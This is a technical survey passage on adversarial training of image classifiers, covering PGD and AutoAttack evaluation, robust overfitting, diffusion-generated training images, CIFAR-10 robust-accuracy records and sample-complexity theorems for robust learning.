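# Generated training images and the limits of robust accuracy

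## Robust accuracy, adversarial training and the gaps in question

An adversarial perturbation is a small change that an attacker makes to an input so that a machine-learning classifier misclassifies it. On photographs the change is usually too faint for a person to notice, yet it can make an otherwise excellent network classify a horse as a dog. The standard defence is adversarial training, which trains the network on perturbed images. It works only in part, and it works better with more data. Since 2021, much of that data has come from generative models. Adding millions of generated images to the training set has raised accuracy under attack by many percentage points, though each further tenfold increase has helped less. These gains may mean that robust classifiers lack training samples, but the limit could also lie in training length, network size, generator quality, or test images whose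 labels no longer fit once an attack has altered them.

Most of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10, a small dataset with 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck). Each image measures 32 by 32 pixels and has three colour channels, so it consists of 3,072 integers from 0 to 255. The perturbation budget is usually 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, which measures the largest change to any single number. An attacker may therefore change all 3,072 numbers, but none by more than 8, about 3% of the range.

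Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly after an attack within the budget. Since the attacker can leave an image unchanged, robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy.

### Training on attacked images

Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters θ to make its average loss small, the loss being a number that grows as the network's output departs from the correct label. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its present form by placing an attack inside that average:

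$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le 8/255} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\right]$$

Here x is an image, y its label, δ the perturbation and 𝒟 the distribution from which images come. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the allowed perturbation with the highest loss for a given network and image. The outer minimum is the training. A network that brought the whole expression close to zero would resist every perturbation within the budget, whatever algorithm the attacker used. Nobody has access to 𝒟, so training replaces the expectation with an average over 50,000 training images. A shortage of samples could do harm by making that average a poor estimate.

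For a deep network nobody can solve the inner problem exactly either. Projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates it. The attack starts from a random perturbation within the budget and repeats one step:

$$\delta^{t+1}=\mathrm{proj}\left(\delta^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_{\delta}L(\theta,\,x+\delta^{t},\,y)\right)$$

At each step, the attack uses only the sign of the gradient, which shows whether raising or lowering a pixel value would increase the loss. For example, if the step size α is 2/255 and the attack has so far raised a value by 7/255, a positive sign increases the perturbation to 9/255, and the projection cuts it back to the budget of 8/255. A negative sign reduces it to 5/255. The attack updates all 3,072 values at once, then computes a new gradient at the altered image. Mądry and colleagues used 7 such steps in training on CIFAR-10, and 10 has since become common.

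After the last step, training proceeds as if the perturbed image were an ordinary example. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, justifies this shortcut for smooth functions. Deep networks do not quite meet its conditions, but Mądry and colleagues found that the loss under attack still fell steadily. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate that a training iteration with ten attack steps takes about nine times as much computation as a normal one.

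The 2017 network reached 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% robust accuracy against a 20-step attack. With ordinary training, the same design reached 95.2% clean accuracy. Small networks trained against a strong attack gave every image the same label, although they could learn the task from clean images. Mądry and colleagues explained that a boundary separating whole boxes around the training points has to be more complex than one separating only the points.

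Many later studies train with a variant called TRADES. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the error under attack into two parts, the images that the network already gets wrong and the images that it gets right but that lie within the budget of its decision boundary. Their loss has a term for each:

$$L(f(x),y)\;+\;\beta\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}L(f(x),f(x+\delta))$$

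The first term is small when the network labels the clean image correctly, and the second is small when its output hardly changes under attack. The weight β (1/λ in the original notation) sets the balance between them. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) defines the second term as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. When Zhang and colleagues raised the weight from 1 to 5 on a small CIFAR-10 network, robust accuracy rose from 44.68% to 50.64% and clean accuracy fell from 87.01% to 81.72%. The second term does not contain the label y, so an image of uncertain class can still contribute to it, which is useful when the extra images have no human labels.

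### What AutoAttack measures

Any robust accuracy measured by running attacks is an upper bound on the true figure, because a stronger attack might succeed where the ones tried failed. Mądry and colleagues had some evidence that PGD was reliable, since restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several images gave very similar final losses. But PGD can also fail badly. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced failures to its fixed step size and to the usual cross-entropy loss. When a network assigns almost all probability to one class, the gradient of that loss rounds to zero and the attack has no direction to follow. On one published CIFAR-10 network, dividing the outputs by a constant, which changes none of the network's decisions, restored the gradient and gave a much lower robust accuracy.

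Croce and Hein's AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that choose their own step size, and one of these uses a loss that is unaffected by rescaling the network's logits. FAB, which also uses gradients, looks for the nearest point that the network labels differently. Square Attack uses no gradients and only queries the network. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the network classifies it correctly under all four attacks. Croce and Hein tested more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers and got a lower figure than the published one in all but two cases, by more than ten points in 13 of them. They proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test, not as the strongest possible attack. For the adversarially trained networks relevant here, PGD with 40 steps tends to give figures only about one point higher than AutoAttack, but that is enough to make small differences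 between studies meaningless when one used PGD and the other AutoAttack.

### Robust overfitting

Standard deep networks usually keep improving on test images, or at least do not get worse, the longer they train. In adversarial training, however, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that robust accuracy on test images peaks soon after the first cut in the learning rate and then declines, while it keeps rising on the training images. They named this robust overfitting. Their error rates imply that robust accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 fell from 56.8% at its best to 48.6% at the end of training. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, it fell from 37.3% to 14.5%.

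In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) report a run that is a convenient reference case because its figures come from AutoAttack. They trained a WRN-28-10 (a wide residual network with 28 layers and ten times the standard width) for 400 epochs, each one pass through 50,000 images, using only the CIFAR-10 training set. Robust accuracy fell from 54.37% at epoch 91 to 45.29% at the end. Clean accuracy fell by only two points over the same period, so most of the loss was specific to robustness.

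A simple remedy for overfitting is early stopping, which keeps the network from the epoch that scores best on held-out images. Rice and colleagues showed that plain adversarial training with early stopping matched TRADES and nearly every other improvement then available. Weight penalties and the usual image augmentations did no better than early stopping, and wider networks scored higher but still overfitted. Adding 500,000 images labelled by an ordinary classifier did beat early stopping, raising the best robust accuracy of a smaller network from about 53% to about 60%. Many people understandably concluded that the training set was too small. Wang and colleagues call this a widely held belief but say the cause of the overfitting is still debated.

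### Diffusion models and FID

Those 500,000 images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection since withdrawn because of offensive content. Generative models offered another source of images, and diffusion models matter most here. A diffusion model is a network trained to remove noise that has been added to real images in varying amounts. To produce a new image, one starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, removing some of the noise at each step.

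The usual yardstick for the result is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. One passes a set of real images and a set of generated images through Inception, a network trained for ordinary image classification, and summarises its internal features for each set by a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ. Then

$$\mathrm{FID}=\|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

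with r for real and g for generated. Lower is closer. Wang and colleagues got an FID of 35.54 when they sampled CIFAR-10 images from one diffusion model in 5 steps, and 1.82 when they allowed it 20. The measure registers differences that people miss: images from two models with FIDs of 3.17 and 1.97 look the same to the eye. It also has a blind spot that matters for any argument about samples. Wang and colleagues computed it against the CIFAR-10 training images themselves, so a generator that copied out the training set would score a perfect zero. A low FID is no evidence that the images are new.

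### Three gaps

Papers on this subject use the word "gap" for several different things. Wang and colleagues, for example, describe both a generalization gap between training and test images and a gap between clean and robust accuracy.

The search for more images started because of the extra-data gap, the difference in robust accuracy between training with and without images from outside CIFAR-10. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) reports that the best network of 2020 reached 65.87% robust accuracy with additional real images, while the same model reached 57.14% without them. Generated images closed this gap of nearly nine points within about a year. But the gap compares two training recipes at only one amount of extra data, so it doesn't show where further data would stop helping.

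The train–test gap is the difference between a network's robust accuracy on its training images and on unseen images. Wang and colleagues put it at nearly 60 points at the end of a run without generated images. That must be slightly too high, since their table gives a final test accuracy of 46.47% under PGD, which limits the gap to at most 53.5 points, but a gap of about half of all images is still remarkable. Robust overfitting widens this gap but is not the same thing. In the theoretical paper *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024) construct networks that fit their attacked training data almost perfectly and still do well on new data under certain conditions, yet they conclude that some robust generalization gap is inevitable.

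Another gap separates robust accuracy from clean accuracy, or from human accuracy on the same attacked images. The best network of Bartoldson and colleagues scored 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust, and they estimate human accuracy on the attacked images at 90.46%. Some of this gap may have nothing to do with learning. Zhang and colleagues give a toy example in which points lie on a line and the label flips at intervals as wide as the budget. A classifier that knows the true rule gets every clean point right and every attacked point wrong, and no amount of extra data changes this. In their theory, Gowal and colleagues assume that no realistic image lies within the budget of another with a different label, so real images would not have this problem. But Bartoldson and colleagues found that some of the attacked images that fooled their network were invalid, meaning that people no longer see them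 as their original class. Some of these clearly showed a different class, which is hard to reconcile with the assumption.

Closing one of these gaps does not necessarily close another. In the TRADES experiment above, the gap between clean and robust accuracy shrank by 11 points with no added images, and almost half of that came from a drop in clean accuracy. The train–test gap can also narrow because accuracy on the training images falls, as Wang and colleagues saw when they added generated images. The extra-data gap had closed by 2021, but the best network of 2024 still lost 20 points under attack.

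The baseline also matters. In the WRN-28-10 run, early stopping alone added nine points, about as much as the extra-data gap of 2020. Comparing generated images with the final epoch of an overfitted run therefore overstates their benefit, because it includes points that early stopping would have added.

### Two meanings of "too few samples"

Sample complexity is the number of samples that learning takes, and it comes in two versions. Let a learner A be a complete training procedure, and let n_A(r) be the smallest number of independent samples from 𝒟 with which A reaches an expected robust accuracy of r. This is the sample complexity of a learner. The sample complexity of the problem is the smallest such number over all possible learners:

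$$n^*(r)=\min_A\, n_A(r)$$

The theorems people cite when they say robust learning needs more data are, in part, lower bounds on n\*, which apply to every method. Experiments provide evidence about n_A for the method they test. If adversarial training of a WRN-28-10 improves with a million more images, then that procedure was short of data at 50,000, but a better procedure might have had enough.

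Generated images force us to distinguish a shortage of samples for every learner from a shortage only for the learners people have tried. Suppose the generator has learned only from the same 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. The generator and classifier then form a single learner that has seen 50,000 samples, however many millions of images the generator supplies to the classifier. Whatever robust accuracy this learner reaches is evidence that 50,000 samples were enough for that accuracy and that plain adversarial training was using them poorly. The argument doesn't rule out a true shortage of samples at accuracies nobody has reached yet. Each gap therefore has to be examined separately to see whether it comes from too few samples at all and, if so, which kind of shortage it is.

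## How generated images are used in training, and the accuracies reached

A generator and a classifier can be treated as one learner with 50,000 samples only if no other images enter the pipeline. Gowal and colleagues met this condition in 2021, and most later work on CIFAR-10 follows their procedure with small changes.

### The method step by step

Gowal and colleagues mainly used DDPM (denoising diffusion probabilistic model), an early diffusion model that its developers had trained on the CIFAR-10 training set and put online. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) report that the developers confirmed they had used no other images to train it, in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, an earlier paper from the same DeepMind group. Gowal and colleagues sampled from the model until they had 100,000 images of each class, one million in all.

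DDPM produces images without class labels, so Gowal and colleagues labelled them using a WRN-28-10 trained on the same 50,000 images without adversarial training. This labeller classified 95.68% of clean test images correctly, but less accurate labels still helped. With a labeller of 74.47% accuracy, a WRN-28-10 trained adversarially on the generated images reached 58.15% robust accuracy, compared with 60.73% with the better labeller and 54.44% without generated images. Wang and colleagues didn't need a labeller because their generator, EDM (elucidating diffusion model), takes a class as an input, so an image generated for the input "horse" gets the label horse.

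Some studies then filter the images. For two weaker generators, Gowal and colleagues sampled five million images and kept the 100,000 per class that the labeller scored highest, but they used DDPM's images without filtering. Wang and colleagues kept the best-scoring fifth of five million EDM images to make a set of one million, but kept every image for larger CIFAR-10 sets. Their small and large sets therefore differ in selection as well as size, so comparing them does not test the effect of quantity alone.

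The generated images then join the real ones in a mixed training objective:

$$\min_\theta\;\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{train}}}\Big[\max_{\delta}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\hat{\mathcal{D}}}\Big[\max_{\delta}L(\theta,x+\delta,f_{\mathrm{NR}}(x))\Big]$$

Here 𝒟̂ is the distribution the generator samples from, f_NR is the non-robust labeller, and both attacks stay within the usual budget. The weight α is the share of real images, so α = 1 is plain adversarial training. In practice, each batch contains real and generated images in that proportion. Wang and colleagues set α to 0.3 with one million generated images and to 0.2 when they used more.

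An epoch in these papers means 50,000 images, however many the generator has supplied. With α at 0.3, 15,000 of them are real and 35,000 are generated. A run of 2,000 epochs processes 100 million images. If α is 0.2 and the pool holds 50 million generated images, each generated image is used 1.6 times on average and each real image 400 times. A bigger pool therefore makes repeats rarer without lengthening training, since the number of epochs is chosen separately.

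The training itself is usually TRADES with ten attack steps, plus weight averaging. Alongside the network's parameters θ, one keeps a running average θ′ and uses that average for testing:

$$\theta'\leftarrow\tau\,\theta'+(1-\tau)\,\theta$$

With τ = 0.995, the average covers roughly the last 200 training steps. Rebuffi and colleagues suspected that averaging helps mainly when there is no robust overfitting, so that the networks being averaged are not getting worse. They could test this without new images by using CutMix, which replaces part of one training image with a piece of another. Without averaging, CutMix did no better than early stopping, but it did prevent the overfitting. With averaging added, robust accuracy kept rising to the end of training. The score of a WRN-28-10 went from 54.44% to 57.50%.

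### The CIFAR-10 record to 2024

The starting point is the 57.14% robust accuracy reported in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), by Gowal, Qin and colleagues. They trained a WRN-70-16, which has 267 million parameters compared with 36 million in a WRN-28-10, for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 alone. Rebuffi and colleagues repeated the experiment with 400 epochs and got 57.17%, so doubling the training length made almost no difference.

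With pseudo-labelled images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the same design reached 65.87% in 2020. Rebuffi and colleagues got 65.88% in their own run, using 500,000 of these images and 800 epochs. With CutMix and weight averaging but no extra images, the WRN-70-16 reached 60.07%. This closed about a third of the gap between training with and without extra images, so at least that much of the gap came from how people were using the 50,000 training images.

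One million DDPM images raised robust accuracy more than CutMix did, to 63.58% on the WRN-70-16. Adding CutMix to them gave 64.20% after 800 epochs, a gain of 0.6 points, whereas CutMix alone had added about three. On the smaller WRN-28-10, adding CutMix to the generated images gave no gain. The benefits of the two methods seem to overlap a good deal, as one would expect if much of each comes from stopping robust overfitting. The gain also depends on the generator. Images from BigGAN and VDVAE, which are not diffusion models, raised the WRN-28-10's accuracy by 1.55 and 1.07 points, compared with 6.29 for DDPM images, and only the DDPM images stopped the overfitting.

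Later in 2021 Gowal and colleagues sampled 100 million DDPM images, trained a WRN-70-16 for 2,000 epochs and reached 66.10%. Real images had already given 65.87%, and 66.56% when Rebuffi and colleagues combined the Tiny Images with CutMix. Generated images therefore roughly matched real ones in 2021, but 200 times as many were needed.

Generated images pulled clearly ahead in 2023. Wang and colleagues trained a WRN-70-16 for 2,000 epochs again, but with 50 million EDM images, and reached 70.69% robust accuracy. Clean accuracy, measured on ordinary images, also rose, from 88.74% for the DDPM network to 93.25%. In the same year, Peng, Xu and colleagues kept the 50 million images and the 2,000 epochs in *Robust Principles* but modified the architecture. This raised the record only to 71.07%, as Bartoldson and colleagues note.

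Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71% robust accuracy in 2024 with a WRN-94-16 and 300 million unique images. They used fitted scaling laws to choose the set-up. The training run took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, a very large amount for a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel images. It lasted 10,000 epochs, according to Wu, Song and colleagues in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025).

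### Vision transformers

A vision transformer (ViT) cuts an image into small patches and combines them using attention, a learned weighting of every patch against every other. ViTs had a reputation for needing too much data to be robust on a dataset as small as CIFAR-10. Wu and colleagues trained them on the 50 million EDM images that Wang and colleagues released. Their ViT-B/2, with 85 million parameters, reached 71.31% robust accuracy after 2,000 epochs, slightly more than wide residual networks three times its size.

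The lead at this length is small. Wu and colleagues compared several settings by their AutoAttack scores on the test images, and the best scored 71.31%. With the TRADES weight of 5 that Wang and colleagues used, the ViT-B/2 scored between 70.52% and 71.07%, depending on how much the training softened the labels. The optimiser is less likely to explain the difference. Wu and colleagues replaced the usual stochastic gradient descent with Lion, a newer method. The transformer trained badly without Lion, but the same switch improved a WRN-28-10 by only 0.11 points.

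Longer training made a bigger difference. The ViT-B/2 rose to 72.52% after 6,000 epochs. The larger ViT-L/2, with 302 million parameters, scored 72.17% after 2,000 epochs and 74.97% after 10,000 (one of the paper's tables has 74.94%). The 10,000-epoch result is above the 73.71% that Bartoldson and colleagues reached, and the ViT-L/2 used one sixth as many unique images.

Wu and colleagues also varied the mix of real and generated images when training a ViT-B/2 for 1,000 epochs, and measured robust accuracy with a 40-step PGD attack. The model reached 56.85% with real images alone, 73.56% with generated images alone, and 73.77% with nine generated images for every real one. They did not use early stopping, so some of the 17-point difference between the first two results must be robust overfitting in the run on real images. Including real images in the mix raised accuracy by only 0.21 points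 over generated images alone, which suggests that the classifier gains little from training on the 50,000 real images once the generator has learned from them.

In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) reached 72.03% with a ViT-B/2 by adding a term to the training loss. They used the same 50 million images and 2,000 epochs as Wu and colleagues, but also used features from the diffusion model that had generated those images. A diffusion model's inner layers compute these features while it removes noise from an image. The added loss term pulls the classifier's features of an attacked image towards the diffusion model's features of the original, after a small trainable network translates between the two.

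The same term raised the accuracy of a WRN-34-10 trained without generated images from 55.27% to 57.71%. For a WRN-28-10 trained with 20 million generated images, it added only half a point. The networks differ, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that the generated images already provide some of the same information as the features. Huang and colleagues also tried taking the target features from a network of the same design that had been trained to classify noisy images instead of generating clean ones. With one million generated images, the WRN-28-10 then reached 62.62%, below the 63.35% it reached without the term. Training on noisy images is apparently not enough to produce useful target features, and the generative training matters.

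### Scores that stronger attacks lowered

RobustBench, the public leaderboard for this problem, lists each network's AutoAttack score but ranks networks by their best known robust accuracy, which is lower than the AutoAttack score if another attack has reduced accuracy further. It counts networks trained on generated images as using no extra data, under the same convention that treats generator and classifier as one learner. As of April 2026, Bartoldson and colleagues ranked first on CIFAR-10 with 73.71%, and none of the highest entries was newer than 2024. The leaderboard did not list the 74.97% reported by Wu and colleagues, so that figure rests on their own evaluation.

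A defence can hold up better against AutoAttack than against other attacks, so RobustBench also accepts results from attacks designed against a single defence. The clearest case near the top of the leaderboard is MeanSparse, an operator added to a trained network to suppress small variations in its features. It raised the AutoAttack score of Bartoldson and colleagues' network to 75.28%, which would have been the record. A version of PGD that replaces the operator with a smooth approximation when computing gradients cut this to 73.10%, below the unmodified network's 73.71%. On Peng and colleagues' network with MeanSparse, the same attack cut the score from 72.08% to 68.94%, also below the score without the operator.

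The accuracy of a defence based on differential equations fell further, from 71.28% to 64.20%, when evaluators reused attacks computed on the network it was built from. The scores of the plain adversarially trained networks in the record have changed by no more than about a tenth of a point. The transformers of Wu and colleagues are also plain adversarially trained networks, which is some reason to expect their scores to hold too.

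### CIFAR-100, SVHN and ImageNet

CIFAR-100 has as many images as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes, so each class has only 500 training images. A WRN-70-16 reached 30.03% without extra data in 2020 and 36.88% with additional real images. Gowal and colleagues got 33.49% with one million DDPM images. Wang and colleagues got 42.67% with 50 million EDM images and 2,000 epochs, nearly six points more than the WRN-70-16 trained with additional real images. Their network still ranked first on RobustBench in April 2026, and MeanSparse was again moved down, from an apparent 44.78% to 42.25%. Wu and colleagues report 44.07% for a ViT-L/2 after 6,000 epochs.

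On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house-number digits, a WRN-28-10 reached 56.83% robust accuracy without generated images and 60.90% with one million from DDPM. Wang and colleagues reached 61.85% with one million from EDM, and 64.01% with 50 million and twice as many epochs.

The evidence from ImageNet is more limited and less consistent. This dataset has 1,000 classes of larger photographs, and the perturbation budget is 4/255. Gowal and colleagues trained a ResNet-152 with and without five million DDPM images. The generated images raised robust accuracy by 2.27 points after 100 epochs (from 40.04% to 42.31%), but by only 0.86 points after 200 epochs (from 44.44% to 45.30%). Training for twice as long on the real images alone raised it by 4.4 points. With a smaller ResNet-50, the generated images raised it only from 42.57% to 42.75%.

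Huang and colleagues found much larger gains with four million images from a newer diffusion model. A ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network, improved from 49.40% to 54.34%, and a ViT-B/16 from 51.62% to 54.88%. Aligning the networks' features with those of the diffusion model raised the accuracies to 56.42% and 55.53%. Both networks started from DINOv3, a family of networks pretrained without labels on images from outside ImageNet, so they had already seen more than the original training set. If anything, this makes the gains more surprising, since the pretraining might have supplied whatever the generated images could add. The generated images did not help against every attack. Under an ℓ2 budget, which limits the overall size of a perturbation instead of its largest single change, adding them lowered the ViT-B/16's accuracy from 53.26% to 50.75%.

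### What changed from one record to the next

The table gives the main CIFAR-10 results with their settings. For the Tiny Images it uses the rerun by Rebuffi and colleagues.

| Source | Network | Extra images | Epochs | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) | WRN-70-16 | none | 200 | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| Rebuffi and colleagues | WRN-70-16 | 500,000 real | 800 | 90.51% | 65.88% |
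| Rebuffi and colleagues | WRN-70-16 | 1 million, DDPM | 800 | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| Gowal and colleagues | WRN-70-16 | 100 million, DDPM | 2,000 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| Wang and colleagues | WRN-70-16 | 50 million, EDM | 2,000 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Peng and colleagues | modified WRN-70-16 | 50 million, EDM | 2,000 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | WRN-94-16 | 300 million, newer generator | 10,000 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
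| Wu and colleagues | ViT-B/2 | 50 million, EDM | 2,000 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| Wu and colleagues | ViT-L/2 | 50 million, EDM | 10,000 | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| Huang and colleagues | ViT-B/2, aligned features | 50 million, EDM | 2,000 | 95.13% | 72.03% |

Differences in the last column of the table can't be attributed to the fourth column alone, because almost nothing in the table changes by itself. Between the 71.07% and 73.71% results, the number of unique images rose sixfold and the training length fivefold, the network grew, and the generator's FID fell from 1.82 to 1.65. The same problem occurs within single papers. For the WRN-70-16, Wang and colleagues report 65.54% with one million images and 400 epochs, 67.92% with five million and 800, and 70.69% with 50 million and 2,000. Each increase in images came with longer training, and the last also came with a larger batch size.

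A few pairs of runs come closer to a controlled comparison. The networks that reached 66.10% and 70.69% share an architecture, batch size and number of epochs, but the better one used half as many generated images. Most of the improvement probably comes from the generator, although Wang and colleagues also changed how the images were labelled. One of their WRN-28-10 runs used 50 million images and 1,600 epochs and reached 67.17%, while another used 20 million images and 2,400 epochs and reached 67.31%. Repeated runs of this network typically differ by about 0.12 points, so the two scores are effectively equal, and the extra training seems to have made up for having 30 million fewer images.

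The cleanest comparison is of training length. On the same 50 million images, the ViT-L/2 gained 2.8 points when Wu and colleagues went from 2,000 to 10,000 epochs, whereas the WRN-70-16 without extra images gained nothing when its training length was doubled. Perhaps longer training helps only when generated images prevent robust overfitting, in which case there is no single way to divide the gain between images and epochs. Of the two runs of 10,000 epochs, the one with six times as many unique images, from a generator with a better FID, has the lower score, so the number of unique images and the generator's FID do not explain the scores by themselves.

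## Theorems on how many samples robust learning needs

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues worked out how many samples robust learning needs for two data distributions simple enough to analyse. Much of the later work on extra data starts from their results.

### The Gaussian model

Their main model has two equally likely classes, y = +1 and y = −1. An "image" is a list of d numbers with the distribution

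$$x\sim\mathcal{N}(y\,\theta^\star,\;\sigma^2 I)$$

The vector θ\* is the centre of one class and −θ\* is the centre of the other. Each example is its class centre plus independent noise of standard deviation σ in each coordinate. Since θ\* has length √d, a typical coordinate of it has size 1, and the budget ε is on the same scale. The learner has to estimate θ\* from examples.

A single example can be enough for clean accuracy. Given one labelled point (x, y), a linear classifier can use the vector w = yx and label any new point x′ as sign⟨w, x′⟩. Schmidt and colleagues proved that if σ is at most a certain constant times d^{1/4}, this classifier has a clean error of at most 1% with high probability, however large d is.

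For robust accuracy they used the average of n examples, w = (1/n) Σ yᵢxᵢ. Its robust error is very probably at most 1% once

$$n\;\ge\;c_2\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

for budgets between ¼d^{−1/4} and ¼. At smaller budgets one example is still enough. The lower bound nearly matches this. If θ\* is itself random, with a standard Gaussian distribution, and σ is of order d^{1/4}, then every learning algorithm has an expected robust error of at least (1 − 1/d)/2 whenever

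$$n\;\le\;c\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}}{\log d}$$

A classifier can get an error of one half by giving every point the same label. The bound applies to non-linear classifiers and to learners with unlimited computing power, so it is about the sample complexity of the problem, not just of one learner.

### Why an attacker makes the noise matter

The score ⟨w, x′⟩ is a sum of d products. On a clean point, the signal's contributions add up, while the noise's contributions have random signs and mostly cancel. An attacker can prevent this cancellation by moving every coordinate of x′ by ε against the sign of the corresponding coordinate of w, which lowers the score by ε Σ|wⱼ|. Absolute values don't cancel, so noise in any coordinate of w helps the attacker, and the learner has to average it away in all of them.

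For example, let d be 10,000, every coordinate of θ\* be +1 or −1, σ be 6 and ε be ¼. When w comes from a single example, a new point of class +1 has an average score of about 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 3,650, and the classifier gets only about 0.3% of clean points wrong. The attack lowers each score by about 12,100, which makes the average score negative, and the classifier gets about 72% of points wrong. Averaging nine examples reduces the noise in each coordinate of w from 6 to 2. The average clean score stays at about 10,000, but the attack lowers each score by only about 4,500 and the standard deviation falls to about 1,340, so almost no attack succeeds.

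With 160,000 coordinates, a noise level of 12 gives about the same clean error from one example. Reducing the noise to 2 takes 36 examples instead of nine. The number of examples has grown in proportion to the square root of d, increasing fourfold while the dimension increased 16-fold.

The lower bound has a different proof because it must also cover learners that use better methods than averaging. Given n examples, the best guess for θ\* is μ′, their average multiplied by n/(σ² + n). Based on these examples alone, new points of class +1 have a Gaussian distribution around μ′, and new points of class −1 have one with the same spread around −μ′. If no coordinate of μ′ is larger than ε in absolute value, the attacker can subtract μ′ from every point of class +1 and add it to every point of class −1. Both classes then have the same distribution, so no classifier can do better than random guessing.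 The attacker uses the same perturbation for every point in a class and doesn't need to know the classifier.

The theorems leave the constants c and c₂ open, and the values in the proofs are too loose to be very useful. For CIFAR-10's 3,072 numbers and ε = ¼, the upper bound is 64ε²√d, or about 222 examples. The lower bound is less than one example at the highest noise for which the proofs guarantee 1% clean error from a single example. At that noise level, the lower bound rules out robust learning from one example only when d exceeds 100 billion. The averaging classifier already fails at 10,000 coordinates, so the effect appears at a much smaller d than the proof can establish for all learners. The rate of growth is more reliable than the constants. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 49 times as many numbers as a CIFAR-10 image, which would multiply the requirement by seven, other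 things being equal.

### The Bernoulli model

Schmidt and colleagues wanted to know why robust training worked so much better on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, most of whose pixels are nearly black or white. Their second model therefore has coordinates that are either +1 or −1. One class has a pattern θ\* made of these values, and the other has the pattern −θ\*. Each coordinate of a point matches its class pattern with probability ½ + τ.

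One example is again enough for 1% clean error if τ is at least of order d^{−1/4}. With 10,000 coordinates, a match probability of about 62% per coordinate is enough. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, at least on the order of ε²d/log d. They can only withstand budgets of order d^{−1/4} here, and at such budgets the bound is about √d, as in the Gaussian model. If the budget exceeds 3τ, every linear classifier has a robust error of at least one sixth, even with unlimited data.

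A small change to the classifier removes this problem: it replaces each coordinate with its sign before computing the score. An attacker with ε = 0.9 can lower a +1 to 0.1, but the sign of 0.1 is still +1. For any budget below 1, this thresholding step recovers the original point exactly, and one training example is then enough for 1% robust error.

The two models are about equally hard for clean accuracy, but for robust accuracy one needs about √d examples and the other, the Bernoulli model, needs one. Whether robust accuracy takes more data than clean accuracy therefore depends on the distribution. In the Bernoulli model it also depends on the kind of classifier, so testing only linear classifiers would wrongly suggest that the problem itself needs more data.

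### Training on parts of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN

Schmidt and colleagues also tested how much data real networks need. They trained convolutional networks on nested random subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and attacked the networks with 20 steps of PGD. For each subset size and attack strength, they kept the best result over several training budgets and, on SVHN, over two network sizes. On all three datasets, reaching a given accuracy took many more images with an attack than without one. SVHN is the most informative because it has more than 600,000 training images. Clean accuracy there levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy did.

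On MNIST they also replaced the first layer with a fixed thresholding layer, in which one channel subtracts ε from each pixel and sets negative results to zero. If ε is 0.1 and an attacker brightens a black pixel from 0 to 0.1, the channel still returns 0. With this layer, the networks needed significantly fewer images to become robust. The original network could have learned such a layer, so the change only built in knowledge about the data that the network would otherwise have had to learn from examples. The same layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, whose pixels are not close to binary.

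These experiments measure the sample complexity of a learner, although Schmidt and colleagues meant to measure a property of the dataset. They took the best of several settings, but all of these were versions of adversarial training with similar networks. Comparing the number of images needed for equal accuracy also has a weakness. It may simply be harder to reach 80% robust accuracy than 80% clean accuracy, or even impossible, and there would then be a gap between the curves whatever the cause. Schmidt and colleagues made a fairly careful claim about CIFAR-10, limited to one type of network. They wrote that the dataset "may not be large enough to train a standard convolutional network robustly".

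### Unlabelled images as the missing samples

In 2019 four groups independently asked whether the additional examples need labels. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) uses a version of the Gaussian model in which n₀ labelled examples, instead of one, are enough for a clean error of at most one third. With labelled examples alone, robust learning in this model takes about n₀·ε²√(d/n₀) of them. Carmon and colleagues proved that n₀ labels are enough if the remaining examples are unlabelled.

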